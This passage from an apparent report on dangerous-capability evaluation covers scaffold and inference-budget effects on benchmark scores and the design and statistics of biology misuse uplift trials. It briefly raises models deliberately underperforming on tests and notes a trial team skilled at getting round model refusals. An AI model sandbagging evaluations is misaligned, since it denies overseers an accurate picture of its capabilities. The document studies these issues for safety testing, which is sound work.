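The 2026 studies of scaffolds compare the effect of elicitation with the effect of changing the model. Zhang and colleagues found that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they all used the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 9.5 points. Across a wider range of models, the choice of model matters somewhat more than the choice of scaffold. A statistical fit in *Coding Agents Have Converged* puts the best and worst models 47.9 points apart and the best and worst scaffolds 37.6 points apart. *Efficient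 Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that on a sufficiently hard benchmark, a scaffold will rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one.

### What academic papers leave out

Outsiders who want to check a developer's verdict may turn to published research. Gringras and Salahshoor audited this research in a paper that first appeared in May 2026. They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. A language model extracted the details from these papers, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand.

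Few papers gave enough information to judge how well they had elicited the model's capabilities. Among those with accessible full text, 71.9% described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Only 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model, though this rose to 3% among papers from 2026. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

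The models were often out of date as well. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by roughly three quarters of that distance. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because most papers did not give their test dates and the audit relied on assumed ones. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.5 points.

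Testing an old model is a different problem from eliciting a current one poorly, although both make AI look less capable to a reader who misses the details. A setting that a paper doesn't disclose is also not necessarily weak. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so their audit cannot show how many conclusions would change. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to have tested models further behind the best available, but found no such pattern.

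### Is the gap shrinking?

Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that led to success. Researchers disagree about whether this has closed most of the elicitation gap.

Those who think the gap has shrunk, or at least stopped growing, argue that reinforcement learning is a thorough form of elicitation. They say a model that has practised a huge number of programming tasks has already found most of the methods that a clever prompt would suggest. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, against 74% in a better setup. METR's work on scaffolds also improved performance less than six months of further training by developers did. On this view, models may still be under-elicited on tasks whose results are hard to check, but testers can roughly bound the error by assuming that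 a model could do as well on those tasks as on the ones it practised.

The opposing argument is that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and that users know far more about getting results from models today than they did three years ago. Developers move on to the next model before anyone has explored the current one, and a better method may exist even if a tester cannot think of it. A more worrying possibility is that elicitation will gradually become less effective as models grow more capable, perhaps because some of them deliberately underperform. A limit based on practised tasks would not account for this decline.

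The experiments give some support to both sides. GPT-5.4's gain of about 7 points on command-line work fits the view that little is left to elicit where models have practised most. But the general-purpose scaffold halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, so poor elicitation can still lower the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning. Fulcrum Research also doubled a 2026 model's scores on an unfamiliar task. In the same company's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, the newer Claude Fable 5 beat every other model at small budgets but did no better than Opus 4.6 at the largest, which suggests that it was not making full use of its resources either.

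One participant in the dispute proposed a more direct test of whether the best elicitation known today lets the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago match current ones. If it does not, most of the recent progress must have come from the models themselves. But this test would measure the elicitation gap on ordinary tasks, and capability thresholds often concern tasks that developers have good reason not to train for. Even someone who argued that the gap has stopped growing found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation work could make models much more helpful for building biological weapons.

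## How much does the inference budget change the result?

Testers limit the tokens, steps, money or time that a model can spend on one attempt, because tokens cost money and testers have deadlines. When researchers raised these limits, the effect ranged from almost nothing on a set of medical questions to a sevenfold increase in the length of hacking task that the best models could complete.

### Why a cap lowers the score

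A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to a solution. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a test in which a model running on the researchers' own computers had to build simulations. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, it passed 1 of 48 runs, because it had usually spent the whole budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. In four further runs, the software enforced the higher limit but the instructions still stated the lower one, and the model passed all four. The gain therefore came from the larger budget itself, not from telling the model about it.

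A cap matters only if the model reaches it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of software security tasks, allows 90 minutes per task. Models with private weights used all of that time on 23.3% of tasks, compared with 4.6% for openly available models, so the limit held the open models back less often. Even a model that reaches the cap may have been repeating itself without making progress, in which case more tokens would not help. To find out, testers have to raise the cap and run the test again.

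An agent quickly uses up a budget of millions of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent usually rereads the whole record of its work at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the hundredth. That adds up to about 5 million tokens over the 100 steps.

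### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) covers 289 programming and hacking tasks. For each task, it compares the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, wasted effort probably doesn't explain the pattern. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the fitted power, so they are only a rough guide.

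Suppose a model can complete any task that would take a person up to ten hours, but needs 500,000 tokens for each of those hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it fails every task longer than five hours, so a tester would conclude that it can handle only five hours of work. Real tasks vary more than this, so the cut-off is less sharp. But in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

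Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why a model might use more tokens. The task may be larger, so it would also cost more for a person to do, or the model may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. A fixed spending cap restricts both. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a $10 cap is 10% of the human cost of a one-hour task, but only 0.25% of the human cost of a 40-hour task.

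Many programming benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI and METR developed the benchmark MirrorCode to give models much larger budgets. In it, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks. A $10 cap would have stopped that run at 4% of its final cost. The Decoder reported that a single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The models had probably seen the original programs during training, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that this helped, although the models also rebuilt several programs that passed a check for memorisation.

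### One long attempt or several short ones

A model can use its inference budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. A long attempt gives it time to explore, notice mistakes and build on earlier work, while several short attempts help if it tends to commit to a bad idea early, because each one starts fresh. If a task needs at least 3 million tokens, a budget of 10 million allows three attempts that could succeed, but if the budget is split into ten attempts of 1 million each, all ten will fail.

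A second limit on long attempts is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It was 200,000 tokens for some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, so in the example with 1,000 tokens per step, the record would no longer fit after 200 steps. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Compaction also slows token use, because the model then has a shorter record to read at each step. But a summary can leave out something important, such as a password found in the first hour, so poor compaction can waste a large budget.

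Testers can plot score against tokens by following a single long run and noting when it succeeds, or by giving separate runs different budgets. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, points out that the two curves agree only if the model works the same way however many tokens it expects to have left. A person who has a week for a job plans it differently from someone who has a day, and a well-elicited model might do the same. A curve taken from long runs may therefore understate what the model could do with a small budget if it knew the limit in advance.

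### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Until late 2025, testers had a good reason to keep budgets modest. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and soon stopped making progress, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, presents evidence that this had changed. AISI and the company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, and both used compaction or something similar.

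The recent models improved when given inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also improved, but by less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is 5.4 points per doubling. If the capability threshold were 20%, the model would score about 17.5% at 10 million tokens and cross the threshold at about 14 million. Two competent testers with different budgets could therefore disagree about whether the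 same model had crossed the threshold.

These budgets are small for an attacker. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. Testers pay more in total because they need many attempts at many tasks.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed with a $2 cap per attempt, 20% with a $10 cap and 25% with a $50 cap. If every attempt spends up to its cap, a success costs $200, $50 and $200 respectively. A tester using this method would choose the $10 cap and report a 20% success rate, but an attacker who cares more about getting in than about the price could use the $50 cap and reach 25%.

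AISI says the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely. It also could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's. Old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

### Results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended this research beyond hacking. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all with the same simple scaffold. They also used earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, with ten models tested on 71 short exercises and five on the simulated network attack.

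In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task, five under each of two conditions. In each attempt, it could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. In one condition, a submission returned only confirmation that the answer had been saved. In the other, it returned whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended after a correct answer. An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, which is generous when the model cannot identify the correct one.

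The table compares the largest budget that other testers typically use with the one in this study. The gains are averages across models and both conditions, and the ± figures show their spread.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
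| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads on the first two benchmarks are nearly as large as the gains, so the average doesn't predict any one model's gain well. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because there were only 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 points.

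Budgets can matter for programming even though the gains on the two programming benchmarks were small. Testers already allow a lot of tokens there, and the study less than doubled the largest typical budget. Raising a lower budget makes a bigger difference. In July, AISI reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the typical budget is tiny, and a budget hundreds of times larger still added almost nothing.

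Extra tokens raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right, and by 8.3 points when they did not. A user who cannot recognise the right answer, perhaps to a difficult chemistry question, may therefore gain less from a large budget.

Attempts often ended before the token budget ran out. To save money, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a second model judged that the last three or more submissions were equivalent. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where a third exhausted the budget. As in Fulcrum Research's poetry experiment, a better scaffold might have kept the models working, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

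McFadyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each model divided its budget among ten parallel attempts. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench when spent on one long attempt, but apparently did when split among ten short ones. Some of that gain may not be real, because the automatic grader was inconsistent and the best of ten inconsistent scores tends to be too high, though they argue that the grader's errors cancel out.

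The budget a model needs before ten attempts are better than one also depends on the task. It was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam and more than 5 million on the others. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with a single long attempt.

### The slope at the cap

A single score gives no sign of whether the model was still improving when time ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap, which compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

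slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from a doubling of the token budget by about 0.30 gives the gain from a tenfold increase. If a model scores 42% with 5 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, its slope is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the curve kept rising at that rate, the model would need about three times the 10-million-token budget to reach a capability threshold of 50%. A later section discusses whether testers can trust such forecasts, but a steep slope already shows that the measured score is not the model's maximum.

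McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the short hacking exercises, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the typical budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally continued to improve.

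A few extra successes can push a slope over this cutoff. On TerminalBench, each model made 430 attempts per condition, and two extra successes in the second half of the budget would produce a slope of 1.5.

Performance can stop improving with a larger inference budget for several reasons. On the simulated network attack, the performance of both the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the attack's steps. Performance can also level off because the run has a limit on steps or time, or because the model has lost track of its earlier work.

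### Time horizons depend on the budget

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Testers run the model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve of its success rate against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. A token cap makes the model fail some long tasks it would otherwise complete, which lowers the curve at long task lengths and shortens the horizon.

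The effect is large. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models on its short hacking exercises was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. According to The Decoder, the company Lyptus Research found a similar effect on its own 50% horizons, with GPT-5.3 Codex going from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

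The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the longest exercise in the set at 12 hours, with only six exercises at eight hours or more. If the set had not changed by July, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the longest exercise. Few experts had completed the six longest exercises, so the lengths of those exercises are also partly estimates.

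In May, AISI gave two reasons for keeping the cap at 2.5 million tokens, although it knew the cap understated what models could do. A constant cap made new results comparable with old ones, and without it the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but a test designed to keep scores in a measurable range is a poor basis for concluding that a model is below a threshold.

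A larger budget also makes AI appear to improve faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Because the trend is exponential, a 60% steeper trend means the horizon grows about fortyfold at the larger budget in the time it takes to grow tenfold at the smaller one. A developer who used the slower trend to decide when to test again would wait too long.

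The same multiple of a time horizon can reflect a large or small increase in task difficulty, depending on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that software tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, an increase from 2 to 14 hours is a real gain in difficulty, while an older model's increase from 3 to 21 minutes, also sevenfold, would mean very little.

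### Why the gap is wider for newer models

Extra tokens help only a model that can keep a long task on course. Suppose an older model has a 5% chance of getting irretrievably stuck at each step, and a newer one has a 1% chance. A small budget is enough for 40 steps and a large one for 200. On a 40-step task, the older model succeeds 13% of the time and the newer one 67%. On a 200-step task, the older model practically never succeeds, however large the budget. The newer one succeeds 13% of the time with the large budget, an ability that a test with the small budget would miss.

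McFadyen and colleagues' task-level results fit this explanation. They divided the progress between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve at least twice, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens on only four.

Training may explain some of this. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that some models benefit from extra computation only up to the most they used on a task in training, while others keep improving beyond that point. He calls the second ability "compute extrapolation" and considers it fairly recent. It makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for, because developers can no longer assume that they have already seen the best a model can do during its training runs.

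Some evidence suggests the opposite. A model that needs fewer tokens for a task is less likely to reach the cap, which narrows the gap. Newer models also gain less from parallel attempts. Their scores clearly rose faster with added tokens than older models' scores on three of the six benchmarks, but the other three showed little or no such pattern.

If a developer keeps the same test from one model to the next, the elicitation gap can grow, because a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

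### Giving models as much labour as people

Benchmarks often compare AI with people who had far more resources. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr of METR argues that models should get "adequate labor", meaning that a model can use tokens until it stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

One of his examples is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars, but the models' attempts cost a few dollars at most. On PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published research, people scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long. That may have been fair in April 2025, when models stopped improving after a few hours, but he expects models a year later could use the extra time. He also says METR's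 researchers were sure that scores on one of their benchmarks would soon level off as they added attempts, but the scores kept rising.

Spending more on inference does not always produce better results, however. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need to spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then let agents spend more than $10,000 and looked for the spending level at which people would have achieved as much. That level was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The better agents were better value than people at first but then fell behind, while the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR's setup was inefficient, since most of the money went on running experiments, but METR doubted that a more efficient one would have changed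 the best results much.

For a threshold decision, the spending of the actor of concern is a more relevant standard than human spending. At AISI's average price of $10 for an attempt at its 50-million-token limit, even a lone amateur could afford many attempts, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens uses less than even the poorest attacker could afford. Testers can usually afford the larger budget too, since five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550. Time may be the harder constraint. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) points out that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens while developers leave less time for testing before release.

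Almost all the large gains come from tasks that a computer can check. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can test its own work, such as by running code or trying out an attack, and help less where feedback is slow or unreliable. In March it noted that METR's results cast doubt on whether every kind of task benefits, even within programming. None of these studies used tasks that only a laboratory experiment could check, which is the kind of task that biological weapons thresholds cover.

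## Do trials with human participants understate how much a model helps misuse?

Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with a model and without it. Researchers use them for practical work, such as a novice growing cells in a dish, where a computer cannot check success as it can for a hacking attempt. The published trials probably understate what a practised, persistent user could get out of the same models. But they also err in the other direction by sparing participants many of the obstacles a real attacker would face, and researchers do not yet know which error is larger.

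### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign each participant at random to one of two groups. The control group can use the internet, including search engines, videos and scientific papers, and the other group can use the model as well. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. If participants chose their own group, the group with the model might do better because more skilled or determined people had chosen it. With random assignment, the groups differ in skill and determination only by chance.

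The control group has internet access because much sensitive information is already public, and a model that only repeats what a search would have found does not make anyone more dangerous.

Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 succeed with the model. The uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference and 1.5 as a ratio. Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Here it is 15/85 divided by 10/90, or about 1.6. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. A rise from 60% to 90% also gives a ratio of 1.5, but an odds ratio of 6.

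METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the largest laboratory trial, points out that these trials measure a combination of the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it. The participants are in effect doing the elicitation, so if they write worse prompts or give up sooner than the actor of concern would, the trial has an elicitation gap, just as an automated test with a poor scaffold does.

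### What the main trials found

The first two of these trials of large language models (LLMs) appeared in early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams wrote plans for an attack. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), individuals answered research questions. Two trials from February 2026 gave newer models to novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the novices worked in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they solved biology problems on a computer.

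| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Result with the model, against internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours per person | 3.30 against 3.52 on a 9-point scale | difference of about −1.2 to +0.8 |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts, 50 students | 5 hours | accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 (experts) and 0.25 (students) | not given; not significant after correction |
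| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 8 weeks, 156 hours | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the main tasks | ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | up to 13 hours for the longest task | accuracy of over 17% against about 5% | odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |

Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested two models from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made without one, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). The interval in the table, calculated from the teams' individual scores, is also consistent with a moderate gain.

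The make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Of three extra teams, two with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model. The third, which was skilled at getting round a model's refusals, had the highest score, 5.24. However, this was mainly due to its careful reading of academic papers, and its plan did not go through the joint scoring session that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

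In OpenAI's trial, half of each group could use GPT-4. Those participants gave more accurate and more complete answers on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had made only that comparison.

In 2025, Anthropic ran its own trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that these trials showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using very few participants, in some cases only 8 to 10, and for testing a single model at a time, although an attacker could combine several.

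Hong and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation Active Site, recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without access.

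The other results were more favourable to the models. People with access to them did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks. It is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

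Zhang, Knight and colleagues, working with SecureBio and the company Scale AI, tested novices with and without access to several leading models. Participants did better with the models on seven of eight sets of tasks. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is 12 percentage points higher, or about 3.4 times as high. The 47 participants with programming experience were randomly assigned to work with or without models. The other 10, who had no science background, alternated between the two on successive tasks.

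### Why participants may get too little out of a model

The clearest sign of poor elicitation comes from the computer-based trial, in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested the models alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, although they had no way of knowing which model was best. More than 80% of them tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. On the difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, at 27.8% compared with 21.1%.

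Inexperienced participants may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but got them right no more often than the control group. The models' errors partly explain this result, but an experienced user could have caught some of them or given the model better tools.

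People who are still learning to use a model get less from it than they would after months of practice, which lowers their group's average. Hong and colleagues gave everyone only four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups. During the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. However, neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. If inexperience held them back, it was probably in how they used the models rather than how much.

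Short time limits can make a trial understate how much a model helps, because a model can help someone revise an answer or recover from a mistake only if there is time left. In the computer-based trial, scores with models rose over time on most sets of tasks, while scores without them hardly changed, so a shorter limit would have produced a smaller measured uplift. In OpenAI's trial, only 2 of 100 participants ran out of time, so the five-hour limit itself may not have mattered much. But the typical participant spent about three hours on five tasks, while an attacker could return to the same problem for weeks.

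A participant with little motivation to succeed may accept the first answer or never open the model. In OpenAI's trial, a small but notable share of those with access to GPT-4 did not use it. If a fifth of the group never uses the model, and those people would have gained as much as the rest, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth. OpenAI notes that real attackers might also dismiss a model that could have helped them. Most participants who answered written questions for Zhang, Knight and colleagues were paid by the hour with no reward for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat or to persist.

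In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers rely too much on the barrier to misuse posed by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn from a teacher. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They conclude that models can put into words much of what such a project needs. The laboratory trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model. But very few completed all three main tasks, so written help had not removed every practical barrier.

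**Refusals.** When a model refuses a question it could have answered, its user gets no help. One of the models in the RAND trial refused so many detailed questions that teams went back to searching the internet. OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, but gave the students the public version. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. This may be one reason the students gained less, although the experts also asked more detailed questions. Refusals were less of a problem in the later trials. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous exchanges. In the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants given models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

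**Old models.** A trial may measure an old model correctly and still understate what its successors can do. According to METR, developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four leading models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later, and caution against treating them as an estimate of the worst risk the best models could pose. A trial also misses the tools that people later build around a model, as does any test held soon after the model's release.

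**Some tasks are too hard to show uplift.** If nobody in either group finishes, measured uplift is zero, even if the model helped people reach the eighth of ten steps instead of the second. Both groups in the computer-based trial scored zero on one programming task. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate of 5% hid a probable benefit, which appeared when Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

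A trial can also understate uplift if its task gives the control group too much help. In the longest task set by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, everyone received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with them scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search the literature, which a model could have helped with.

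### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no uplift

A result is statistically significant if it would have a low probability, usually below 5%, of arising by chance when the model has no effect. A trial's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if the model has an effect of a given size. When power is low, a trial will usually fail to find a significant difference even if the effect is real.

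Suppose that 5% of people can complete a task with the internet alone, that a model doubles this to 10%, and that a trial has 80 people in each group. The expected difference is 5 percentage points, or 4 people. Its standard error is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 80 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 80) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

To be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must be more than 1.645 standard errors, or about 6.8 points. The expected difference is smaller than that, so the trial finds a significant result only when chance makes the observed difference larger than expected. Its power is about 33%, so it would miss a real doubling about two times out of three. To have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, it would need about 470 people in each group.

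This formula is approximate, and the exact test that suits such small numbers is stricter. If 4 of the 80 people in the control group succeed, at least 12 of the 80 with the model, three times as many, must succeed for the difference to be significant.

Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the main tasks. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and they estimate that the trial therefore had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. With so few successes, two more in the group with models would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

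A result that is not significant can still rule out a large effect. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −9 to +6 points for the actual difference in the trial, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely for these participants. But the forecast also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial is not strong evidence against that, because its interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

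Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power further. If researchers make ten comparisons at the 5% level, they have a good chance of at least one false positive, so the simplest correction tests each comparison at the 0.5% level. OpenAI made a correction of this kind, but notes that such methods guard against false positives, and that missing a real effect may be far worse in tests for dangerous capabilities.

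It would be more informative to compare the whole interval with the amount of uplift that would call for stronger safeguards. If that amount were a doubling of the success rate, the laboratory trial would not have ruled it out. But there is no agreed figure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common thresholds for several companies and found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a number.

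As with automated tests, more data would narrow the interval without removing the bias, which here comes from the participants' inexperience.

### How trials can overstate real-world help

Trials also remove obstacles that real groups face. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that contained the right materials among irrelevant ones, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. Mouton and colleagues note that the need to avoid police attention severely limits real groups, and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder than writing it.

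Supplying materials can make a trial overstate the difference between success rates with and without the model while understating their ratio. Suppose a model raises success at a task from 10% to 20% in a supplied laboratory, but only one in ten real attackers would get as far as having such a laboratory. If the model doesn't help them get one, the real success rates are 1% and 2%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference is 1 percentage point instead of 10. If the model does help them get one, the real ratio is higher than 2.

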